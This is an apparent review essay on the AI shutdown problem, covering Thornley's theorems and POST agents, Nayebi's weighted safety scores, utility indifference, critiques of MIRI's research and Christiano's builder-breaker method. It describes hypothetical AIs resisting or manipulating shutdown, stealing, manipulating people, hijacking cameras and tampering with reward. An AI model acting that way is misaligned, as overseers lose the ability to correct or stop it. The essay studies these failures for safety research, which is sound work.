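The 2015 results apply to agents that maximise an expected score. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three more general theorems. One, which Thorstad examined, covers agents that can influence whether anyone presses the button and that prefer one outcome to the other. Another shows how common such preferences are.

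Suppose an AI discovers between zero and five facts in a life that is either short or long. Within each length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Thornley assumes that its preferences are transitive, that they don't depend on what other options are available, and that they are complete. Completeness means that if the AI is neutral between two options, any improvement to one of them, however small, makes the AI prefer that one. The AI can then be neutral between a given short life and at most one of the long ones. So it is neutral about at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one, and it has a reason to interfere with the button in the other 30 or more.

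The remaining theorem is about patience. A useful AI must sometimes accept less now for more later. Thornley shows that any such AI will sometimes accept less now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and that a more patient AI will give up more.

These impossibility results apply only to agents that meet all their conditions. Thornley treats the conditions as a list of assumptions that a designer might break, but admits that on a quick look none is clearly both feasible and helpful to break.

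### Agents that don't compare short lives with long ones

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping the completeness requirement. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the AI. A POST agent prefers some short lives to other short lives and some long lives to other long lives, but it never prefers a short life to a long one or the reverse, however good or bad either is.

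People have milder preferences of this kind. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, yet always choose mint chocolate chip over plain mint. No single set of scores can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both mint flavors, which would need different scores from each other.

In practice, each option in a choice about the button usually leaves some chance of both a short life and a long one. Thornley argues that a competent POST agent will then compare the options separately for each length, and will never give up points merely to make one length more likely. The AI in the earlier example can give up one point to obstruct the button. If nobody presses the button, the AI gets 10 points by leaving it alone and 9 by obstructing it. If somebody does, the AI gets 3 either way. Leaving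 the button alone is better in one case and no worse in the other, so the AI does that, although obstruction would give it a higher average.

Such an AI behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. They might still save money and plan for next year, but they wouldn't spend anything on trying to live longer.

One premise of the argument is that resisting shutdown always requires the AI to give up something it values. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true and discusses exceptions, such as an AI that happens to build its factory on top of the only button. The proposal also needs a way to train these preferences. Thornley's method gives an AI less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues developed the method in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). In small grid worlds, their agents learned to collect coins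 almost as well as possible for each length while showing almost no preference between lengths.

Several objections remain. One is that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and might complete its preferences to protect itself. Yudkowsky has made a version of this objection. Thornley answers that the agent could instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

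POST agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an AI can earn a dollar honestly, with a 1 percent chance of being shut down early, or steal two dollars, with a 99 percent chance of being shut down early. If it isn't shut down early, it will earn another hundred dollars either way. It steals, because stealing pays a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut it down and retrain it, since it won't resist.

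The problem of managing the news also returns. The mechanical arm that presses the button after a setback still improves the case in which the button stays unpressed, so a POST agent will want to build it if doing so takes few enough resources. Thornley concedes this, but points out that the AI has to commit itself before the news arrives. Once the setback has happened, it no longer has any reason to spend resources on getting the button pressed. Thornley expects such commitments to take substantial resources, and expects any that don't to be easy for people to notice.

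Thorstad objects to the loss of performance. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent visits a square that extends it to five, which gives the agent time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent visits the square, but a POST agent chooses between the short and long games at random, even if the long game offers far more coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each agent with the best possible result for a game of the same length. They acknowledge that it differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

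*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the related objection that an agent ignoring how likely each lifespan is will treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Developers can reduce this problem by training the AI to give less weight to improbable lifespans, which Thornley shows is possible, but they would have to fix those weights in advance.

POST is therefore a partial fix. It removes the usual reason for an AI to resist shutdown, but it somewhat reduces performance and leaves a narrower version of a failure that Soares and colleagues found in 2015.

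### Paying the AI to defer

Another of Thornley's conditions is that the AI doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, in effect drops it. Nayebi gives the AI five scores, in descending order of weight:

- waiting for human approval;
- keeping the off switch working;
- telling the truth;
- avoiding irreversible side effects;
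- doing the task.

The AI gets +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it. The designer gives this score so much weight that nothing the AI could gain on the task would make up for the difference. Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the AI's best policy is always to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch alone, whatever the human and the AI each know.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment where the AI can switch itself off or rewrite its own reward, and where some catastrophes earn mildly positive reward. Nayebi presents the five separate scores as the solution. But the AI still adds them into one weighted total, so the button's protection comes from the large reward for deferring.

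The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker. It assumes that every safety margin is larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the next round counts compared with the present one and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score. One of these margins can't exceed the weight on avoiding side effects. M is more than four times that weight, because it includes it and three larger ones. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below one ninth, meaning the AI hardly cares about its next move. Even then, the limit on the chance of failure grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error in the learned scores by more than a billion.

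Nayebi meets the requirement about helpers by stipulating that every new AI inherits the same five scores. If an attacker changes those scores, the guarantee no longer applies. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an altered AI will ever misbehave, though it is feasible to check whether it misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

Nayebi thinks the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of measuring the five things accurately. MIRI considers that problem far from ordinary. It warns that an AI trained to be corrigible is liable to learn a brittle substitute for corrigibility, which looks right in training but goes badly wrong once the AI is more capable. Thornley similarly argues that if an AI is trained to dislike tampering, nobody can currently confirm that the dislike is strong enough or that it covers every form of manipulation.

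### Other proposals

Koen Holtman published a design in 2019 that stays closer to utility indifference. Holtman proved that, under stated boundary conditions, the agent meets six formal requirements, five of them from the 2015 paper. Thornley objects that the agent would behave as if it were certain it won't shut down, making long-term investments even when a shutdown is almost certain. Thornley also objects that the agent would have no reason to preserve its ability to respond to the button, which contradicts Holtman's proof unless Thornley's cases fall outside the boundary conditions. Thornley adds that Holtman specifies a score without giving a way to train an AI to pursue it. The design works within Holtman's formal model but is at most a partial fix outside it.

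*Corrigibility Transformation* takes an existing goal and constructs a version of it that accepts correction. The paper reports that this version meets all the 2015 requirements except the one about helpers, and offers an extension to cover that one. Unlike the Off-Switch Game, the method doesn't assume the AI already tries to do what people want.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) deliberately gives up the third requirement and proposes an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If the AI escapes human control and reaches its own off button, it presses the button and does no further harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI might do something terrible to make people press the button for it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this danger is less serious than it looks, but it still limits their proposal to a partial fix.

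*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the button as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. The other proposals mostly use the three ingredients in its title one at a time. With non-Archimedean utilities, some considerations outweigh any amount of others. Nayebi's large weights are meant to imitate this.

Max Harms's proposal to make corrigibility the AI's only goal would remove the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements. The AI would have no separate work goal, so it would lose nothing by making its helpers obey. But the proposal is untested, and MIRI's warning about brittle stand-ins applies to it as much as to Nayebi's.

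"Corrigibility" (2015) analysed utility indifference and rejected it as a complete solution, although one of the paper's co-authors had invented it. MIRI's 2025 account says corrigibility is important for the long run but "doesn't seem like a live possibility today". That judgement implicitly covers the designs Holtman, Thornley and Nayebi had published by then.

### The tally

| Proposal | Status | What goes wrong or remains open |
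|---|---|---|
| Swap U1 for U2 at the press | Failed | The AI protects itself from the swap |
| One score, V, for both cases | Failed | The AI steers towards whichever case scores higher |
| Balance the scores once | Failed | Good or bad luck upsets the balance |
| Utility indifference | Partial fix | The AI manages the news and neglects its helpers' buttons |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Partial fix | Errors in how the AI learns the goal can remove its reason to obey |
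| Seeking shutdown | Partial fix | The AI may manipulate people into pressing the button |
| Holtman's design | Fix within its model | Critics dispute how it behaves elsewhere, and it lacks a training method |
| Thornley's theorems | Impossibility result | They rule out only agents that meet every condition |
| POST | Partial fix | Recklessness, lost performance and some managing of the news |
| Nayebi's five scores | Fix for one round, partial beyond it | The AI must learn the scores accurately, and the longer guarantee needs extreme impatience |
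| *Corrigibility Transformation* | Fix for four requirements | Obedient helpers need an extension |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | Untested | Training may produce a stand-in |

The swap, the single score and the one-off balance all fail because at some point the AI expects to do better with the button in one state than in the other. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, the 2015 results follow directly from expected utility maximisation and need no special theory of shutdown. That supports the theorists' claim of a shared cause, but it also means the three failures amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

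Utility indifference removes that cause but still fails, because the AI plans as if nobody will press the button. POST has a milder form of the same problem. With Nayebi's scores and Harms's single goal, the main doubt shifts from how a perfect planner would behave to whether training can give an AI the intended goal at all. The failures of the first four fixes provide little evidence about whether training can do this.

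## Other explanations for the failures

The fixes may have failed for reasons that have little to do with how hard alignment is. MIRI has acknowledged this possibility for another of its projects. In 2017 it began looking for a new basis for AI that would avoid the usual methods of training neural networks and be easier to align. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares writes that the project has "largely failed". He is unsure whether MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory caused the failure. MIRI kept most of this work private, so outsiders can't determine the cause either.

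Poor execution or a flawed theory could equally explain why nobody at MIRI solved the shutdown problem. Critics add that too few people have worked on it, and that MIRI's leaders dismiss whole lines of research after showing only that one version fails.

### Too little effort

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that Yudkowsky's confidence comes largely from his own experience working on alignment, even though society has put very little work into it. A few people searching for a few years could easily miss the solution to a problem of ordinary difficulty. In its 2025 account, MIRI concedes that the effort was small and adds that nobody has offered alignment researchers anything like the seven-figure salaries available for making AI more capable.

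The available figures support this. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, MIRI moved to full-time technical research only in 2013 and spent $1.65 million in 2015. Soares told the foundation that a budget of $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. MIRI was spending about $7.4 million a year by 2020, but its largest research effort in those years was the abandoned 2017 project.

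The wider field is also small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of 300 full-time workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Few of them work on corrigibility. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists six research agendas that address the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural, compared with 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values.

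None of this shows that more effort would succeed. Christiano himself thinks the problem may well be very hard. He argues that alignment research may not succeed as often as research in other fields, because researchers elsewhere tend to choose problems that look just within reach. People took up alignment because it seemed important, without first checking that it could be solved.

If "hard" means "unlikely to be solved in time", the shortage of effort in such a small field is one reason alignment is hard, rather than a rival explanation for the failures. MIRI dropped its 2017 project partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon its leaders expected human-level AI.

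Thomas Kwa, the commenter who compared MIRI's results with the VC dimension, expects ordinary training to achieve much of what the theorists couldn't. In the discussion under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Kwa guesses that AI companies could keep instruction-following models correctable using about 3 percent of their resources, until AI can multiply the economy tenfold. Kwa's rough model measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Each time that length doubles, the necessary corrigibility training also doubles, while total training grows by half. After ten doublings, corrigibility would take up (2/1.5)^10, or about 18, times its present share of training.

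That share would have to start below 0.2 percent to finish at 3 percent. Kwa later conceded that the cost might be higher, because corrigibility may already take up more of the companies' safety budgets than the estimate assumed. Kwa also gives at least a 15 percent chance that corrigibility will have become much worse by then. The growth rates are guesses, but they show that companies could afford to manage a problem for a while even if it remains unsolved in theory.

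### Too little skill, or too narrow a group

Christiano also doubts that MIRI was good enough at research for its failure to be much evidence that alignment is hard. He thinks MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. If he is right, MIRI would probably have failed at corrigibility even if the problem were fairly ordinary. He doesn't trust Yudkowsky's sense of how research progresses either, and cites Yudkowsky's forecasts that physicists would be wrong about the Higgs boson and that AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry.

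The best outside evidence about MIRI's skill is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers examined each of the first four, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote further reviews. A staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one thought that few computer scientists could have produced the paper under review. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

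MIRI (2016) agreed that the reviews were generally negative. But it had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews are only weak evidence of bad research. But if outsiders can't evaluate MIRI's work, it is in a poor position to ask them to trust its intuitions.

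The review also didn't cover the shutdown problem. The five results were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check, and about how a program can reason about programs like itself. The selection favoured newer staff at the foundation's request. Christiano, one of the advisers, tended to be the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work, so his later criticism doesn't come from someone who had always dismissed it.

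Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite its reservations. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) then announced a further $3.75 million over three years. A larger grant is only mild evidence of skill, because funders have other reasons to give. For example, Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant partly to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem.

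MIRI's best answer to the charge of narrowness is that the outside mathematicians it invited to its workshops did no better. But MIRI set the problem, so its guests may have adopted its assumptions too. An open contest is a somewhat better test. With a $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, AI Alignment Awards asked for ideas on the shutdown problem and on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a different goal from the one its developers were training it to have. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, it received 118 submissions. The largest prize, $16,000, went to Thornley for early versions of the theorems and the proposal about incomplete preferences.

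Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable-looking rules conflict. Under the rule of "sane pure bets", an AI that must choose between two options with the same chance of a button press takes the one with the higher average score. Under "weak indifference", the AI prefers any option that scores higher both if somebody presses the button and if nobody does. An AI that breaks weak indifference may sacrifice points just to change the chance of a press. Snyder proved the conflict with a choice between four options, and these numbers illustrate it:

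| Option | Chance of a press | Score if pressed | Score if not pressed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| C | 90% | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| D | 90% | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |

Sane pure bets requires the AI to prefer A to B and C to D. Weak indifference requires it to prefer B to C and D to A. Together, these preferences form a cycle. Snyder showed that such a case exists for any nontrivial goal. Thornley's POST agents satisfy weak indifference because they compare options case by case, so they have to give up sane pure bets.

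The contest supports both sides. Entrants ran into obstacles much like MIRI's, which suggests that a lack of talent at MIRI didn't create them. But Thornley also found a partial way around them that the workshops had not produced, so MIRI may not have tried everything a capable newcomer would. Snyder points out that the conflict between the two rules doesn't make a solution impossible, and Soares, who judged both entries, commented that impossibility results have often revealed ways forward.

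### The wrong model of an agent

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions will act as if it were maximising the average of some score. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity, which Thornley's theorems also use. The third, continuity, rules out any outcome so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The fourth, independence, means that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Alignment researchers call this the VNM model, and MIRI's 2015 results are based on it.

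Kwa thinks these assumptions are too strong and that no better theory supports them. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, calls the model a "dead-end". Kulveit thinks a toy problem that assumes VNM agents with a clean division between beliefs and goals will be hard to reason about, and may have no solution, whatever is true of real AI.

Kulveit's main reason is that thinking uses energy, and a true VNM agent would need more computation than the universe around it could supply. Evolution has optimised animals for a very long time, and they don't behave like VNM agents. Kulveit also thinks the model deals badly with agents made up of smaller agents, and with agents' preferences about their own thinking. Both seem likely to matter for corrigibility, since an AI that accepts correction has to accept changes to its own thinking. Kulveit prefers models in which computation uses up an agent's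 limited resources, but doesn't claim they are the final answer.

One commenter replied that the VNM theorems are the best available for modelling rational agents. The commenter argued that Newton's theory of gravity also has flaws, but nobody rejects its predictions for that reason, and that the VNM model has been a foundation of game theory and microeconomics. Another commenter answered that physicists know where Newton's theory stops working, whereas nobody has a reliable rule for when an intelligent agent will act like a VNM agent. Kulveit instead drew a comparison with the classical theory of heat radiation, which gives roughly the right answer at long wavelengths but predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short ones. People were right to distrust that prediction before anyone had a better theory.

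Another participant in the discussion argued more generally that a theory's prediction of disaster isn't very informative without good reason to think the theory applies to advanced AI, even if it is the only theory anyone has. That seems right, but showing that the VNM model is a poor guide doesn't show that other kinds of agent would accept correction. One commenter who shares many of the complaints about MIRI's reasoning doubts that this model is the problem. They have seen no convincing case that an otherwise capable AI would become corrigible just because people could exploit inconsistencies in its preferences.

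A commenter who debated this with Kwa suspects that a very capable AI would tend to remove such inconsistencies from itself, whatever its developers wanted. Kwa thinks developers could probably train an AI not to complete its preferences, but is extremely unsure whether it should be free to remove the more basic inconsistencies. Kwa thinks that question should be studied by experiment.

Kwa also says that research advanced enough to support the claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book would include about twenty papers like "Corrigibility" and "Utility indifference". Each would examine a different setting, weaken the assumptions in several ways, prove impossibility theorems and work out every way of escaping them. Kwa suggests that MIRI didn't do this because the results might have seemed arbitrary and revealed little about the real world, and because its researchers believed in their original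 setting and wanted a deeper fix. Soares, at least, did want other settings explored. He wrote that Thornley's contest entry would have been better if it had been more concise and had gone much further into what happens when an agent violates the VNM conditions.

Part of this literature now exists, mostly from outside MIRI. Thornley's theorems need weaker conditions than the 2015 ones. Nayebi proves an impossibility result for AIs that see only part of their surroundings, and extends it to worlds where what happens next can depend on the whole past. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* relaxes completeness, continuity and independence. *Corrigibility Transformation* mentions two more examples. One, from 2016, tries to define behavior that accepts interruption, rather than a goal that does. The other, from 2023, adds requirements such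 as keeping people well enough informed to know when a shutdown would help.

So far, these papers don't clearly favor either side. The obstacle remains when several assumptions are dropped, so it isn't just a product of the 2015 model. But Thornley and Nayebi each propose a way around their impossibility results, which makes it harder to argue that the obstacle is inherent in planning.

Thorstad finds questionable assumptions in the newer theorems too. Thornley's original model has no step at which a person asks the AI to shut down. Thorstad illustrates the effect of such a request with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. A request gives an AI evidence that carrying on may be harmful. If the AI cares what people want, it will also see a difference between tampering with a shutdown button before anyone has told it to stop and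 doing so afterward. The theorem's condition that the AI doesn't mind tampering as such would then be false.

This reply only helps with an AI that cares at least somewhat about what people want, and MIRI doubts that developers know how to build one. Thorstad answers that an AI could fall well short of perfect alignment and still stop when somebody urgently warns it of a catastrophe. The theorem doesn't show that the AI would ignore the warning, so anyone who thinks it would needs a separate argument.

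Thorstad also examines a theorem that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published in 2023. They assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best possible behaviour in training. The AI then reaches a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or move on to states it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those other states produces a function that favours staying on, provided the AI cares enough about the future. The AI was equally likely to learn either function, because both fit its training equally well. If there are many such states, most of the reward functions it might have learned will favour staying on.

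The theorem assumes that training has no influence on what an AI values in new situations. Thorstad points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either, even if it has never come across one. Current models do generalise this way, though imperfectly. This objection greatly weakens the theorem, but it doesn't show that an AI will learn the right lesson about shutdown.

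### Writing off an idea because one version fails

Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of attacking particular implementations of a project and then concluding that the project won't help. His example is using interpretability tools, which reveal some of what happens inside a neural network, as part of training. An obvious objection is that an AI might learn to fool the tools. But someone who thinks the research could succeed claims only that some version will work, and later researchers can choose the details. For instance, they might train with some tools and keep others back to check the result.

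Christiano adds that Yudkowsky readily accepts that a future AI will find some way to cause trouble, but is much less willing to accept that future researchers will find some way to prevent it. Christiano thinks that to judge a line of research fairly, a critic has to engage with its strongest existing version, and then ask whether their objection will still be hard to overcome once people know more.

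MIRI's account of the shutdown problem is open to the same criticism. One reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* thought of an apparent solution within minutes, then learned that it was nearly the same as Armstrong's utility indifference, with a known change that stops the AI from managing the news. The reader believes this completely solves the narrow problem of switching an AI between two utility functions, U1 and U2, and wondered why the book treats it as open. Another reader pointed to John Wentworth's proposal to score actions by what they cause. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had suggested trying something similar. Even if these proposals work, they would solve only part of the problem, because MIRI also wanted any helpers the AI builds to obey the shutdown button.

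Theorists don't need to examine every version of an idea if their objection applies to all of them. Thornley's theorems, for example, cover every agent that meets their conditions. And no number of failures could refute the claim that some future version will work, so that claim can't defend a research programme on its own. Christiano's test avoids this problem because it depends on why the early versions failed. More work will probably fix an accidental flaw, but probably not one that follows from the aim of the project.

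### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

If a lack of effort explains the failures, progress should speed up as more people work on the problem. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and Thornley's and Nayebi's papers and *Corrigibility Transformation* all date from 2024 or 2025. That fits the effort explanation, but so few people work on corrigibility that the growth of the whole field is a poor measure. A better test would be for a much larger group to work on corrigibility for several years. The problem would seem more likely to be hard if their proposals kept making the same trade-offs, such as the one Snyder identified, and less likely if the trade-offs kept shrinking.

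Testing whether MIRI lacked skill would require giving the problem to strong researchers who hadn't learned to see it MIRI's way. If they solved it with methods available in 2015, MIRI's lack of skill or its narrowness would better explain the failure. If they ran into the same obstacles without having read about them, it would be hard to blame MIRI. Christiano's claim about MIRI's general ability is easier to check, by giving its researchers the kind of problems that specialists in a neighbouring field usually solve.

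Kwa's series of papers would test the assumptions. If researchers drop a condition that real AI systems don't meet, and the obstacle disappears without much loss of performance, then the obstacle came from the formal model. POST comes fairly close to this, but it gives up some performance, and nobody knows whether very capable AIs will have complete preferences. If researchers instead keep proving similar theorems from weaker conditions, and trained systems turn out to meet those conditions, the formal model is unlikely to be the cause.

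Someone could test the charge of hasty generalisation by listing the objections that Yudkowsky and others made to early versions of techniques such as interpretability, and counting how many still apply to the best current versions. If later researchers have answered most of them with little effort, the original objections were about details. If the same objections still hold after years of redesign by people who knew about them, the techniques probably face a real difficulty.

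## The objection that the search can never report success

Too little effort, too little skill and a poor model of an agent could each explain why researchers haven't found a working fix. These explanations all assume that the researchers would recognise one if they found it. A more radical objection is that they wouldn't. If a theorist's standard is so strict that no fix could ever meet it, the theorist will report failure whether or not good fixes exist. The report is then no evidence either way, however able the theorist is and however many fixes they examine.

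The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of mistake with a fishing net. In the version that the philosopher Elliott Sober discusses, someone catches fifty fish in a lake using a net with ten-inch holes, and every fish is more than ten inches long. Smaller fish swim through the holes, so the catch would contain only long fish whatever was in the lake. It is therefore not evidence that all the fish in the lake are that long. A fair sample of fifty long fish would be strong evidence, because if half the fish in the lake were short, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. Sober argues that the probability of an observation depends partly on how the observer obtained it.

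In its strict form, the objection is that the theorists' search has an acceptance rate of zero, meaning that it would never accept a fix that really works. The number of failures would then be no evidence that alignment is hard. Every failure story could still be true, and the theorists may still discover why certain designs fail. The objection therefore weakens an argument that counts failures more than one that identifies their common cause.

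### How Christiano searches

Christiano's *My research methodology* describes a paper search in unusually explicit terms. He wants a way of training AI for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. The method must also be competitive, so that developers who use it don't fall behind those who don't. Christiano rejects a proposal if he can tell a story in which it fails either requirement.

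Christiano chose this standard partly for speed. Measuring how a training method behaves takes a long time, and the results may change as models grow. Thinking of one way it could fail is often much quicker, and a theorist can use simple or extreme toy cases. He admits that the standard is far stricter than requiring only that a method work in practice, and that meeting it may be impossible.

He follows one line of proposals through three rounds. It starts with human judges rating the AI's predicted videos, a setup in which the AI might learn to produce fake footage. The natural fix is to give the judges AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Iterated amplification and debate are versions of this idea.

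In Christiano's story against the repair, an AI learns how the world works by watching many videos. Its model of the world also covers things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. Training finds this model through a search far more complex than anything the finished AI can do, so it seems impossible to split the search into pieces for assistants. Developers who refuse to use a model they can't check will lose to competitors who use it. If they do use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras, and the assistants can't see those computers either.

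The third proposal, imitative generalisation, searches only for models that a person can understand with help. The chosen model has to seem plausible to that person and let them predict the videos. As a counterexample, Christiano imagined an AI that describes the world purely in terms of atoms and can read the video data directly from its simulation of them. A person who wants to predict the videos then needs all the facts about atoms. To notice that someone has hacked a camera, the person would also need facts about how the atoms relate to people and cameras, but training would leave those out because they would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions.

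On closer inspection, Christiano found that this story contradicts itself, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. But he repaired the story by noting that the AI would have to use approximate concepts, which could still be very different from human ones, and in that case the same difficulty returns. He concluded that the repaired story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

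### Why success might be out of reach

Christiano did reject a story in this example, but that saved the proposal only briefly. Several features of the procedure make that outcome likely.

A breaker can defeat a proposal with one plausible failure story, even an improbable one, so a builder has to answer all of them. Christiano writes that as an algorithm becomes more concrete, it gets "easier and easier to tell a failure story". Only a precise algorithm can win, so every candidate has to pass through the stage at which it is easiest to attack. Detail can also expose a contradiction in a failure story, but Christiano expects concrete stories to sound strange, and he tolerates this until a story conflicts with some clear assumption about the world.

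The word "plausible" also has no fixed meaning. Christiano himself calls the problem statement "incredibly imprecise" about what counts as a plausible story and what a proposal may assume. Theorists in ordinary computer science often start with a vague hard case too, such as a network of two dense clusters with only two links between them, but they can then specify every point and link and check whether the algorithm fails. Nobody can specify a story about the whole world so completely. Christiano thinks this is usually a difference of degree. He cites the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. Alignment doesn't have such definitions yet, so careful people can disagree about whether a proposal has failed. Under the worst-case standard, it fails if even the most easily worried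 of them finds a failure story plausible.

Finally, a proposal gets little credit for removing a failure mode if a breaker can find another. A footnote in alignment researcher Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* discusses AIs that tamper with their own reward signal. Such an AI receives a high reward whenever it tampers, so it can never learn from the signal that tampering is bad. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed collecting feedback about situations other than the one the AI is in, so that people could give a low score to an imagined situation in which it tampers. Demski thinks this makes significant progress, but notes that the AI might manipulate whoever is judging the imagined situations. Someone who counted only verdicts would record another failure, even though the proposal removed the original problem.

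MIRI's work on the shutdown button is less open to these complaints. Its five requirements are fairly exact, and simple arithmetic is enough to show that the early fixes violated them, with no need to imagine a far-fetched future. A designer could in principle prove that a fix meets all five. The objection is stronger when theorists move from formal models to stories about what training might produce, because a fix then has no exact requirement to meet.

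### Two ways to win

Christiano doesn't think he is playing a game he can't win. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works at 25 to 50 percent. He describes two outcomes that he would count as a victory:

- a precise algorithm for which people have tried for years to find a plausible failure story and haven't managed it;
- a general account of why alignment could be impossible, built from what the separate failure stories have in common.

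If he reached the first outcome, he would want researchers to build the algorithm and test it. He expects that experiments could still reveal unforeseen failures, and that the practical work would be much larger than the theoretical work.

Christiano says the 25 to 50 percent comes largely from optimistic intuitions. The project had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and several ideas, including using AI assistants to improve human judgement, had since made it look more manageable. He also thinks the worst-case problem resembles problems in theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often either find a solution or learn why they can't.

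He also has ways of saving a proposal. When every algorithm looks doomed and he can't think of a new one, he adds detail to the existing failure stories to see whether they contradict themselves or anything he knows about the world. If they do, he may add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and discard the stories that violate it. One example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AIs could copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence.

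So the search can end in success on paper, and the strict version of the objection is wrong. It is much less clear whether anyone could satisfy these conditions in practice. Christiano doesn't specify how many years of failed attacks would be enough, or who would have to make them. A proposal might survive because it is sound, because nobody has worked it out in enough detail to attack it, or because few people have tried. His practice of adding assumptions also leaves room for bias, since researchers may more readily decide that the story against a proposal conflicts with what they know, and assume it away, if they like the proposal. How often the search accepts proposals in practice therefore depends on the judgement of the people running it, and the best evidence about that judgement is how they have treated actual proposals, such as the entries to ARC's ELK contest.

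The impossibility account would be more informative than another rejected proposal, because other people could check the reasoning. But it may not be a proof. Christiano expects that if he fails, he will probably have identified some simple situations in which egregious misalignment "feels inevitable". The critics distrust this kind of evidence, a feeling shared by people who have spent years telling failure stories.

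Christiano's own conclusions are modest. He thinks there may be a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and that only experiments matter, and he wants theory and experiment to proceed in parallel. A proposal fails his test if it fails in the worst case he can imagine. Inferring from these failures that alignment will be hard in practice requires a further argument that the worst case, or something close to it, is likely.

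### Turner and Demski

Alex Turner, who also led the work on shutdown and optimal policies described earlier, complained that the builder and breaker game leads researchers into a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. Turner thinks they discard the most promising solutions along the way.

In the diamond example, the developers first train the AI to predict and imitate, then reward it for approaching diamonds. A breaker objects that the AI may come to value the reward instead. Turner conjectures that an AI fresh from its initial training won't have a detailed model of its own training process, though it may know about such processes in general. If the first rewards strengthen its existing concept of a diamond, it will earn further rewards by pursuing diamonds. Training will then put little pressure on it to develop a separate motive to pursue reward.

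Turner accepts that this argument might fail, but would rather find out which training settings make the breaker's objection true than devise an extremely complicated scheme to stop the AI from modelling its feedback. Researchers could take an AI trained by imitation, find the concepts that drive its decisions, and see what reward training does to them. If they had to choose a design tomorrow, they should add up the current probabilities, but they don't have to, so Turner sees no reason to abandon an idea over an uncertainty that an experiment could reduce.

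Demski replied that the builder is free to make this kind of argument, because the game allows probable conclusions. Suppose a builder's plan works as long as at least one of several coins lands heads, and the breaker objects that they could all land tails. The two should work out how likely that is. With ten coins the chance is about one in a thousand, which might still be too high if human survival is at stake, but with billions of coins they can probably ignore it. Demski sees the players as partners mapping out the possible plans, with each taking the lead in guarding against a different kind of error.

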